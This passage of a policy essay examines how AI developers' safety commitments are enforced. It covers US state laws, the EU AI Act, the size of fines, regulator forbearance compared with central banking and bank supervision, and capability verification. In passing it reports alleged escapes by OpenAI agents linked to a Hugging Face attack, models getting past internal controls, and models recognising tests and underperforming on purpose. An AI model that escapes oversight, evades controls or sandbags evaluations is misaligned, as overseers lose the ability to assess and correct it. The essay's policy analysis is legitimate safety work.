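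The dates below come from the three texts. Illinois set a later date only for frameworks and audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also notes. The state's requirements to publish model reports and report incidents have no separate date, so they appear to take effect with the act.

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
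| Publish a framework and follow it | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Justify material changes within 30 days | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Publish a report with each new model | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Report critical incidents | 1 January 2026, within 15 days | 1 January 2027, within 72 hours | 1 January 2027, within 72 hours |
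| File a disclosure statement | None | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 | None in the act | 1 January 2027 |
| Have an independent audit each year | None | None | 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets developers comply with a federal standard instead of the state's own rules, if Illinois has designated that standard as equivalent and the standard requires independent audits.

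The federal government may interfere with the state laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. Under its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

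### What Europe requires

The EU AI Act comes closer to prescribing a result. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, a danger of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and keep the model secure. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. Models on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

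A provider that weakens its internal policy still has to mitigate the risk, because it can't amend Article 55. But the Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 adds some detail. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign have to show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

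The Safety and Security chapter covers four risks in particular: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for error.

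Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce them before proceeding, which can mean withholding, restricting or recalling the model. The American laws would enforce a developer's promise to stop, but they don't require developers to make one.

The familiar weak point is that the signatory both sets the criteria for acceptable risk and applies them. But it must justify its criteria, and the AI Office can disagree. Article 93 of the Act also allows the Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though it is unclear whether the Commission would do this to a popular product.

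Measure 4.2 has no exception for cases where a rival goes ahead with weaker safeguards. A signatory might try to account for rivals in its own criteria, but it would then have to explain why a risk becomes acceptable because another company is also imposing it. The Code does let a signatory do less testing if its model is at least as safe as a reference model that it knows well. A careless rival's new model wouldn't normally qualify as a reference, because a reference model must either have gone through the Code's full process with acceptable risks, or have been on the market before the chapter was published, with no good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

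### Fines measured in minutes

OpenAI's sales were running at about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, or roughly $38,000 a minute. The table compares the maximum fines with that figure.

| Fine | Maximum | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, each violation; New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, each later violation | $3 million | 79 minutes |
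| New York before its amendments, each later violation | $30 million | 13 hours |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, here $600 million | 11 days |

The maximum European fine is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, so a small provider can be fined more than 3 percent of its turnover.

Suppose releasing a model a month early would raise OpenAI's sales that month by 5 percent, or about $83 million. If we ignore the cost of running the model, a $1 million fine would take back little more than 1 percent of the gain, even if OpenAI were certain to pay it. OpenAI would expect to lose money by releasing early if it thought it had more than about a 14 percent chance of having to pay the largest European fine.

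California could match the $83 million only by finding at least 84 violations. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a release that breaks a framework counts as one violation, one for each broken provision or one for each day the model stays on sale. Much of the law's deterrent effect may therefore depend on how a court counts violations.

Even the European fine is small compared with the cost of a long pause. If stopping for a year would cost a company half of its $20 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be 6 percent of the sales it kept by continuing. An order to withdraw the model would be a much better deterrent, because it removes the reason to continue. The Commission can require a withdrawal, but SB 53 provides only for civil penalties when a developer breaks its framework.

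A judgment against a developer would officially establish that it broke its promise, which customers and employees often can't work out for themselves. The developer might reasonably fear that more than the $1 million fine.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said the framework required safeguards against a model at that level acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

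OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the extra safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had found no such autonomy when testing GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report released with the model.

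The Midas Project objected that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already had the world's best results on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI had said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and didn't find the wording ambiguous.

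California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan's report describes a public accusation and mentions no formal complaint to the state. By late November 2026, no finding or penalty over the release was publicly known, so the accusation remains unproven. The lack of a public finding doesn't clear OpenAI either, because the attorney general may have investigated privately or not at all.

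The case shows that SB 53 mostly penalizes a company for departing from its policy without saying so. If OpenAI had rewritten the disputed sentence before the release and published its reasons in time, the Midas Project would have had little to complain about, even with the same model and the same safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called a breach "especially embarrassing" because a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary. The law still has some value, because a company that has to amend its policy in public leaves a dated record of its retreat, with reasons that critics can examine.

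### When a safety promise deceives the public

Laws against deceptive business practices are much older than SB 53 and can carry stronger remedies. In August 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman about the Hugging Face attack, saying OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection statutes (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). California opened a formal investigation and then subpoenaed OpenAI for more information (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), before suing the company on 16 November.

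The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but deliberately removed or left out safeguards during these tests. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations.

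The state makes two claims, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The first rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers or obstructs the public. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, so OpenAI could lose on it even if it had never published a safety policy. In effect, the state is asking a judge to decide afterward how much danger was too much, which is close to having the law set the required result.

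The complaint's title page cites these two laws and not SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that break other laws, so a breach of SB 53 could still matter in a case like this.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A developer that expects to lose whatever it gains by breaking a promise has no financial reason to break it. Losing those profits is a much larger threat than losing $1 million, although the state could find it difficult to work out which profits came from careless testing.

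OpenAI's spokesman said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards. The comparison with other labs is a weak answer to the deception claim, because similar failures at rival labs don't make an assurance about OpenAI's own testing true. It is a better answer to the nuisance claim, since a judge may want to know what a reasonably careful developer would have done.

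OpenAI also faces suits over its existing products. Florida's attorney general has sued the company, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The Associated Press counts at least eight states with suits over harm ChatGPT allegedly did to its users. These suits don't concern catastrophic risk, but the rulings may show how specific a safety statement must be before a court treats it as deceptive.

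Consumer-protection law is probably better at punishing developers that hide a broken safety promise than at preventing them from openly abandoning one. The easiest case would be against a developer that claims to be following its policy when it isn't. A case against a developer that promises to pause and later changes its mind openly, as Anthropic did in February 2026, would be harder because the original promise may have been sincere. The state might have to show that the company never meant the promise, or kept advertising it after dropping it. Broad assurances, such as a claim to take safety seriously, may be too vague to count as legally misleading.

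### Do these laws reward vague promises?

If a developer can be fined only for breaking its own written commitments, its lawyers will want it to commit to as little as possible. Suppose one company promises to halt whenever a model passes a specified test, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both companies' models pass the test and neither company halts, only the company that made the better promise has clearly broken the law and faces a fine.

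This objection is largely right, and the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored were vague before most of these duties existed. The incentive is weaker than it looks, though, because the fines are so small. A penalty equal to 26 minutes of sales does little to deter a breach or to discourage a company from making precise promises. Raising the fines alone would deter both more strongly.

Courts could remove some of the reward for ambiguous wording by reading it against the company that wrote it, as they often do with contracts. Under that rule, OpenAI would have needed the extra safeguards in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute unless its framework clearly excused it. SB 53 doesn't tell judges to read frameworks this way. If they accept the developer's reading of unclear sentences instead, companies will have good reason to keep their frameworks ambiguous.

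Legislatures can also require developers to state their limits with a minimum of precision while letting them choose what those limits are. New York's requirement for detail is a small step in this direction. The European Code goes further by asking for measurable tiers, which makes it harder for a company to comply by using a word such as "severe". A company could still set its tiers too high, but outsiders who saw them would have something definite to criticise.

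The law can impose some duties that don't depend on a company's own framework. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another company's security controls. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI also wants stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal controls. A monitoring rule would also apply to OpenAI's large competitors, including those that had promised nothing, and none of these companies could drop it by revising its own policy.

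## Regulators that must hold firm

A developer can't rewrite a statute, but an official still has to enforce it. Suppose a law forbids the sale of any model above a danger threshold, and the country's most popular AI product turns out to exceed it. An official then has to tell the company, its investors and millions of customers that the product must come off the market. The official has no stake in the company's sales, but may be risking their job, their agency's budget or a later career in the industry.

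A regulator who chooses not to apply a rule whose conditions are met is practising forbearance. The regulator usually has decent reasons. The tests are uncertain, the company has promised to fix the problem, and another month seems unlikely to matter, but all of this will probably still be true a month later.

Governments have faced this problem for decades in setting interest rates and supervising banks. Many of them appointed independent officials to set interest rates and left them a good deal of discretion. The US Congress took some discretion away from bank supervisors.

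### A central banker who worries more than the government

A government that promises low inflation is later tempted to break the promise, because a little surprise inflation raises output. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) argued that society can gain by handing the decision to a central banker who doesn't share the government's preferences and puts "too large" a weight on stable inflation compared with stable employment.

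A simple version of the model shows why. Suppose a government cares equally about missing its inflation and output targets, and the harm grows with the square of the miss. Each point of surprise inflation raises output by one point, and the government would like output to be 3 percent above its sustainable level. People expect this, so inflation averages 3 percent and output stays at its sustainable level. A central banker who gives inflation five times as much weight would bring the average down to 0.6 percent.

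This banker does worse than the government when a shock cuts output by 2 percent. The government would allow enough extra inflation to recover 1 point of the loss, but the banker would recover only a third of a point. A banker who cared only about inflation would recover none of it. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal banker would place a large but finite weight on inflation.

By the same reasoning, a government might appoint an AI regulator who fears catastrophe more than ministers do. But a regulator who considered only the risk of catastrophe would refuse every powerful model, including ones that could save lives, and ministers would soon look for a way round the refusals.

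### Tenure, mandate and budget

Appointing a central banker who will hold firm achieves little if the government can replace the banker as soon as the two disagree. The seven governors of the US Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president may remove them only for cause. If nobody leaves early, one seat opens every two years, so a president can fill just two in a four-year term. The Federal Reserve also funds itself from its own income, so Congress can't punish an unpopular decision by cutting its annual funding.

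The mandate determines which decisions officials can make independently. In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, Debelle and Fischer distinguish goal independence, a central bank's freedom to choose its goals, from instrument independence, its freedom to choose how to achieve them. When they wrote in 1994, New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government set its goals precisely. They preferred this kind of arrangement, in which elected politicians give the bank a clear mandate and hold it accountable for the results.

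For AI, a legislature could similarly set the acceptable level of risk and leave an authority to judge whether a particular model exceeds it. This would partly answer the objection that unelected officials should not decide how much danger the public should accept.

A government can also keep an override but discourage its use. Debelle and Fischer cite a version of Rogoff's model in which the government incurs a penalty for overruling the banker, so it does this only when the disagreement is serious. In Canada, the finance minister can overrule the central bank with a written directive but has to publish it. Ministers have had this power since 1967 and are not known to have used it. An open override is probably safer than a ban, since a determined government might evade a ban by pressuring the official in private.

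Legal protection doesn't stop that pressure. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline*, cite a study of 118 central banks in the 2010s in which around 10 percent faced political pressure in an average year, including some with strong legal independence. If every bank faced that same risk each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years, a bank would have about a 65 percent chance of facing pressure at least once in a decade. Governments also reduce legal independence. Jung and colleagues count 76 countries, out of 155, where a measure of it fell at some point between 1972 and 2023, including 15 that largely reversed earlier reforms.

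The Federal Reserve's own protection came close to failing in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled by only five votes to four that Fed governor Lisa Cook could stay in her post while her lawsuit continues. President Trump had tried to dismiss her over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denied. She called them a pretext for removing her because she would not bow to pressure over interest rates. According to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026), no president had removed a Fed official since Congress created the central bank in 1913. The court ruled for Cook because Trump had not given her a proper chance to answer the allegations. It did not decide whether they were true, so Trump may yet succeed in removing her.

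On the same day, the court removed this protection from almost every other agency. Congress had allowed a president to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause, but Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter without cause. Fritze and Cole (2026) explain in *Takeaways from the Supreme Court’s decisions expanding Trump’s firing power* that the majority overruled a 1935 precedent and held that the president must be able to remove officials who exercise his power. AP's *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the one important exception.

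The majority justified its ruling on grounds of accountability, since voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. But the ruling leaves a US agency head who refuses to approve a popular AI model with no more job security than any other presidential appointee.

### Does independence work?

The best-known evidence comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which compared sixteen industrialised countries. Inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank. Growth and unemployment were much the same either way, so independence seemed to have no economic drawback.

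Later studies raised doubts about both findings. Debelle and Fischer found that countries with more independent central banks lost more output in recessions. In the early 1980s, Germany lost about 3.6 percent of a year's output for each percentage point it cut from inflation, while the United States lost about 1.8 percent, although Germany's central bank was more independent. They concluded that a central bank can be too independent.

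It is also unclear whether independence causes low inflation. Voters who hate inflation may elect governments that both keep it low and protect the central bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* similarly warns that studies may have captured "only the proximate reason for low inflation, not the ultimate reason". Klomp and de Haan's *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (2010) combined 59 studies and still found a link in industrialised countries, but its strength depended on how researchers measured independence and which years they studied.

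Two more recent studies tried to isolate the effect of central bank independence and got different results. In VoxEU's *Central bank independence and inflation*, Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi summarise their study of 60 countries. They estimated that a decade of independence would have changed a country's inflation in 2010 by almost nothing, but the plausible range, from about 1.5 points lower to 1.5 points higher, is too wide to rule out a useful benefit.

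Countries often reform their central banks when their neighbours do, so Jung and colleagues used neighbours' reforms to reduce the influence of each country's own attitudes to inflation on their results. They found that reforms slowed excess money growth over the following ten years, with a significant effect in democracies but not in autocracies. However, neighbours may share attitudes to inflation, so this method probably doesn't remove that influence completely.

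On balance, central bank independence seems to help somewhat, mainly where the public supports the bank's goals. Germans supported a strict central bank partly because they or their parents had lived through ruinous inflation. An AI authority that refused to approve a popular model would lack this source of support, because nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe.

### Forbearance and the savings-and-loan crisis

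Bank supervisors have a similar problem with individual firms. Savings and loan associations, American lenders that funded long-term mortgages with short-term deposits, lost heavily when interest rates rose around 1980. Hundreds would have been insolvent under honest accounting. Their regulator lowered their capital requirements, accepted generous accounting and let many stay open.

The fund that insured deposits did not have enough money to repay the customers of every insolvent lender. To close those lenders, regulators would have had to ask Congress for money and admit how bad things were. If they waited, interest rates might fall. But the owners of an insolvent lender have little left to lose, and many took large risks with insured deposits because they would keep any winnings and the fund would bear the losses. Economists at the federal deposit insurer later estimated the cost to taxpayers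 at about $124 billion.

Political pressure also played a part. In 1987, five senators met regulators who were investigating Lincoln Savings, whose owner, Charles Keating, had contributed to their campaigns or causes. Washington officials later took the case away from the regional examiners who wanted to act. The government did not seize Lincoln until 1989, and its failure cost more than $2 billion. The sequence alone doesn't prove that the senators caused the delay, but regulators may be reluctant to close a company with such political connections.

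Forbearance toward ordinary banks was common too. In its 1991 review *Bank Supervision*, the congressional auditor GAO found that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of 72 cases. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used the strongest measures available. GAO recommended a "tripwire system" in which specific unsafe practices would require regulators to respond promptly and forcefully.

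### The rule of 1991

According to GAO's *Deposit Insurance*, Congress created such a system that year to correct the weak oversight of the 1980s. Under prompt corrective action, regulators sort banks by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do. The table gives the simplest ratio they use. Banks must also meet two others that adjust for the riskiness of their assets.

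| Category | Capital as a share of assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5 percent or more | No required action |
| Adequately capitalised | 4 percent or more | Limits on some expensive deposits |
| Undercapitalised | Less than 4 percent | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Less than 3 percent | Stricter measures |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2 percent or less | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

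The lowest category works much like a default stop inside a company. A regulator can keep the bank open only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures the deposits, agrees and both agencies document why an alternative to closing it would cost the insurance fund less in the long run.

The financial crisis of 2007 was the first severe test, and GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) examined the results. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. Only 30 were both adequately capitalised and off the regulators' problem-bank list at the end of the period.

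The typical bank that failed after going through the process cost the fund 27.7 percent of its assets, compared with 29.1 percent for the typical bank among the 25 that failed without going through it. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. More than 300 banks failed over the whole crisis, costing the fund nearly $60 billion.

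### A trigger that came too late

GAO's main explanation was that capital is a late sign of trouble. Suppose a bank reports capital worth 4.5 percent of its assets, which makes it adequately capitalised, but has not yet recorded losses on bad loans that will eventually reach 6 percent of its assets. The bank is insolvent, with true capital of minus 1.5 percent, but the rule requires no action. Nearly half of the banks that failed after triggering the process had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less.

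Regulators had put more than 80 percent of the failed banks that GAO checked on a watch list within the two years before failure, and the typical bank spent 631 days there. Even so, about 28 percent of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009 received no enforcement action until the last 90 days before failure. Regulators acted faster later in the crisis, when the figure fell to about 8 percent.

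Regulators seem to have followed the rule fairly well once a bank triggered it. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) found that regulators had applied it appropriately but that its reliance on capital limited its effect. Federal regulators told GAO that the rule helped state regulators close failing banks despite "significant pressure to forbear". FDIC officials added that a set procedure was especially useful to state agencies because they had rarely had to close a bank since the savings-and-loan crisis.

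Much of the forbearance had moved to the period before the trigger, when regulators still had a choice. Congress had included a companion provision that let them act on poor management or bad lending before capital fell, but its use was optional, and GAO had already found that regulators made little use of it.

The rule was also less reliable for the largest firms. Washington Mutual, then the country's largest savings and loan, failed without first falling into the lower categories. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to get financial help or extra time. An AI authority might likewise find it hardest to act against the developer that the most customers and government departments depend on.

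An earlier trigger also stops firms that would have been fine. Suppose 5 in 100 new AI models are dangerous, and an early trigger stops 90 percent of those and 20 percent of the safe ones. Out of every 100 models, it would stop 4.5 dangerous ones and 19 safe ones, so about four in five refusals would be mistakes. If releasing a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as stopping a safe one, the trigger is still well worth having, but the regulator would have to defend a record of mostly mistaken refusals.

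### When members judge each other

The countries that share the euro had agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3 percent of national output, with fines as the last resort. The European Commission monitored deficits and recommended action, but national finance ministers had to approve each step by a vote, in which every country except the one under review could take part.

By 2003, France and Germany were running deficits of around 4 percent of GDP. The European Commission recommended moving each a step closer to fines. On 25 November, EU finance ministers failed to reach the required majority for this and put both procedures on hold. Germany had been the main advocate of strict rules in the 1990s, when it expected other countries to break them.

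The ministers had an economic argument for leniency, because cutting spending in a weak economy can make a slump worse. They also had political reasons, since any of their countries might be next and all of them needed French and German cooperation on other matters. The Commission went to the European Court of Justice, which in July 2004 annulled the decision to put the procedures on hold. But the court did not treat the ministers' failure to adopt the recommendations as a decision it could annul. In 2005, the governments loosened the rules.

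Under a 2011 reform, some sanctions would take effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against them, so ministers could no longer block these sanctions simply by failing to agree. But the Commission could still decide not to ask for a sanction. In 2016, when Spain and Portugal faced fines under the new system, the Commission recommended setting the fines at zero.

### Who could overrule an AI authority?

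In Europe, the AI Office supervises the most capable models, but it is a department of the European Commission, not a separate agency. Its staff can investigate a model, but only the Commission can impose a fine or order a recall. Because the commissioners are also responsible for trade and industrial policy, they may have reasons for leniency that the Office's safety staff would not. National governments don't vote on individual cases, which avoids the problem of 2003.

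The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models only since 2 August 2026, and no such fine is publicly known. A contested case would normally take much longer than the few months since then, so the lack of known fines is weak evidence about whether the Commission will hold firm.

Lawmakers have already given way on another part of the AI Act. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, were due to begin on the same day. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force and postponed some of these duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the rest to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

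There was a practical case for the delay. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the technical standards companies needed were repeatedly late and that 14 of the 27 member states had missed the deadline for naming any national authority. But governments were partly responsible for that lack of preparation, which then became a reason to postpone the law. The duties on the most capable models stayed in place.

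The United States has had less continuity. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government but did not let officials forbid a release. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This removed the reporting requirement, so officials could not keep enforcing it even if they wanted to.

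A president can also be stricter than the law requires, as when the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. But such an order lasts only as long as the executive wants it to. Congress could create a licensing agency by statute, and a president couldn't abolish that agency alone. After the Supreme Court's decision in Slaughter's case, though, the president could probably dismiss its leaders for refusing a licence. The court exempted the Federal Reserve partly because of the long history of independent central banks, and a new AI agency would have no such history.

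Britain's AI Security Institute has technical expertise, but Rost points out that ministers set it up without legislation and that it can't compel a developer to hand over a model, change it or hold it back. If a developer declines to give it access before a release, nobody has to tell Parliament. Ministers changed the institute's name and narrowed its remit within fifteen months of founding it. The government has discussed a law that would make testing mandatory, but none had passed by early 2026.

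Because the institute can't block a release, developers have less reason to keep it out, and it may see models that they would hide from a regulator. If Britain eventually gives someone the power to block releases, the institute's findings can inform their decisions.

| Authority | What it can refuse | Who could override a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Through the Commission, it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The commissioners; the EU's courts; Parliament and national governments, by changing the law |
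| US officials under the 2023 order | Nothing; they could only require reports | The president, who revoked the order |
| A new US licensing agency, if Congress created one | Whatever the statute allowed | The president, by dismissing its leaders; the courts; Congress |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing; it tests models that developers choose to share | The developer can release the model anyway |

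### Where the comparison fails

Central bankers get inflation figures every month, and American banks report their capital every quarter. These figures have faults, as the financial crisis showed, but everyone can see when inflation has reached 6 percent against a target of 2 percent. An AI authority has no comparable number for how close a model is to helping someone make a weapon. It has to defend its refusal with a disputed judgment, which a minister or a company can attack more easily than a number.

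Mistakes in the older fields are also easier to repair. A central bank that lets inflation rise can raise interest rates later and accept a recession. When banks fail, the insurer repays depositors and recovers money from the remaining banks. The system could still correct itself even after a loss of $60 billion. An AI developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights can't get them back, and nothing could compensate for a catastrophe that killed many people.

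This difference strengthens the case for an early trigger, even one that produces many false alarms. It also makes the refusals harder to justify in public, because an AI authority that prevents a disaster will usually be unable to prove that one was coming. Bank regulators could point to the savings-and-loan crisis when they asked for stronger rules, and they could study hundreds of failures to learn which warning signs mattered.

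Central banks also had time to earn trust. Jung and colleagues found that the full benefits of reform take about ten years to appear. A new AI authority may face its most important decision long before then, without a record of refusals that proved right.

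## Verification

An authority, a court or the public can punish a broken safety promise only after somebody discovers the breach. To check a promise, outsiders need to find out whether the model reached the capability threshold and whether the developer then did what it had promised.

In the earlier example, a developer gained 6 by skipping a promised pause, so the penalty for a breach had to be at least 6. That assumed the developer was certain to be penalized. If outsiders have a 50 percent chance of detecting the breach, the penalty has to be at least 12, and at a 10 percent chance it has to be at least 60. To detect a breach, outsiders also have to answer both questions correctly. If they have a 70 percent chance of answering each one correctly, and the chances are independent, they detect only 49 percent of breaches.

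False accusations raise the required penalty further. Suppose a developer that keeps its promise still has a 5 percent chance of being penalized by mistake. If detection is 50 percent, breaking the promise adds only 45 percentage points to that risk, so the penalty has to be about 13.3. At 10 percent detection, it adds only 5 points, so the penalty has to be 120.

Raising the chance of detecting a breach from 10 to 50 percent deters as much as making the penalty five times larger. But even certain detection deters nobody unless it leads to a fine, a lawsuit, a lost contract or at least some lost goodwill.

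### What a failed test leaves open

Doing something dangerous in a test proves that a model can do it, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't. A model that fails a task 20 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 14 percent, because a model with that rate would fail all 20 attempts about 5 percent of the time. A far lower success rate would be enough for an attacker who can try a thousand times.

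Testers can reveal abilities they would otherwise miss with a simple technique called best-of-N, which means taking many attempts and keeping the best. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as this one, though it thought there was little risk that it had badly underestimated its models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Asking a model a question doesn't show what it could do with software tools and several hours to work.

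A model can also behave differently because it recognises a test, as Apollo Research showed in earlier work with OpenAI that it cites in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If a model deliberately does badly, a low score may be a poor measure of its ability.

Some thresholds are too high for current tests to measure. METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model can complete with 50% success. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Suppose a developer had promised to stop at 40 hours. A result of "at least 16 hours" would not show whether the developer should have stopped, because the model's horizon could be 18 hours or 80. If horizons double every four months, they take about five months to grow from 16 hours to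 40, and the test would give much the same result throughout.

The next month, METR (2026) started measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how it chose to treat the data. Harder tasks would extend the range, but they are slow to build, because confirming that a task takes a skilled person a month requires someone to spend a month on it.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

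Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its new model has crossed a capability threshold. It runs a test that would detect the capability 60 percent of the time if the model had it, and the test doesn't detect it. The chance that the model has crossed the threshold is still about 15 percent. A policy that requires safeguards unless the developer can bring that chance below, say, 5 percent would cover this model, but a policy that requires them only after proof of a crossing would not.

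Some developers now act when they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra before designating it Critical. Unnecessary safeguards waste some money and annoy some customers, but a missing safeguard on a dangerous model could contribute to a catastrophe.

A precautionary trigger also makes outsiders' work easier, because they don't have to prove that a model is dangerous, only that the developer's case for its safety falls short. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February Risk Report said about automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions.

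By the time the review came out, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR noted that neither the report nor the review applied to it. Later reviews will probably have the same limit.

A precautionary trigger applies unless tests rule a capability out. If no test can do that, the trigger applies to every new model, and the developer will want to get rid of it. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But it had also promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whatever it decided about the threshold.

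A trigger based on comparing a new model with a named older one is much easier for outsiders to check than one based on whether the model could do a researcher's job. They can make the comparison themselves, but can only argue about the model's ability to do the job. Using the comparison resembles Schelling's advice to tie a response to something visible. However, the promised response was a document. A company would probably be less willing to promise a halt if nearly every new model would trigger it.

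### Did the developer do what it promised?

The second question can be very easy or nearly impossible for an outsider, depending on the promise.

| Promised action | Who can check it | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold a model from the public | Anyone | Private access for selected customers |
| Block dangerous requests | Outside testers with ordinary accounts | Looser settings for trusted customers, and tricks nobody has tried |
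| Limit use inside the company | Staff, and evaluators who can read internal records | Work that the records leave out |
| Stop a training run | Staff, and evaluators who can see how the company uses its chips | Similar training under another project's name |
| Protect a model's weights | Security testers working inside the company | Weaknesses outside the systems they test |

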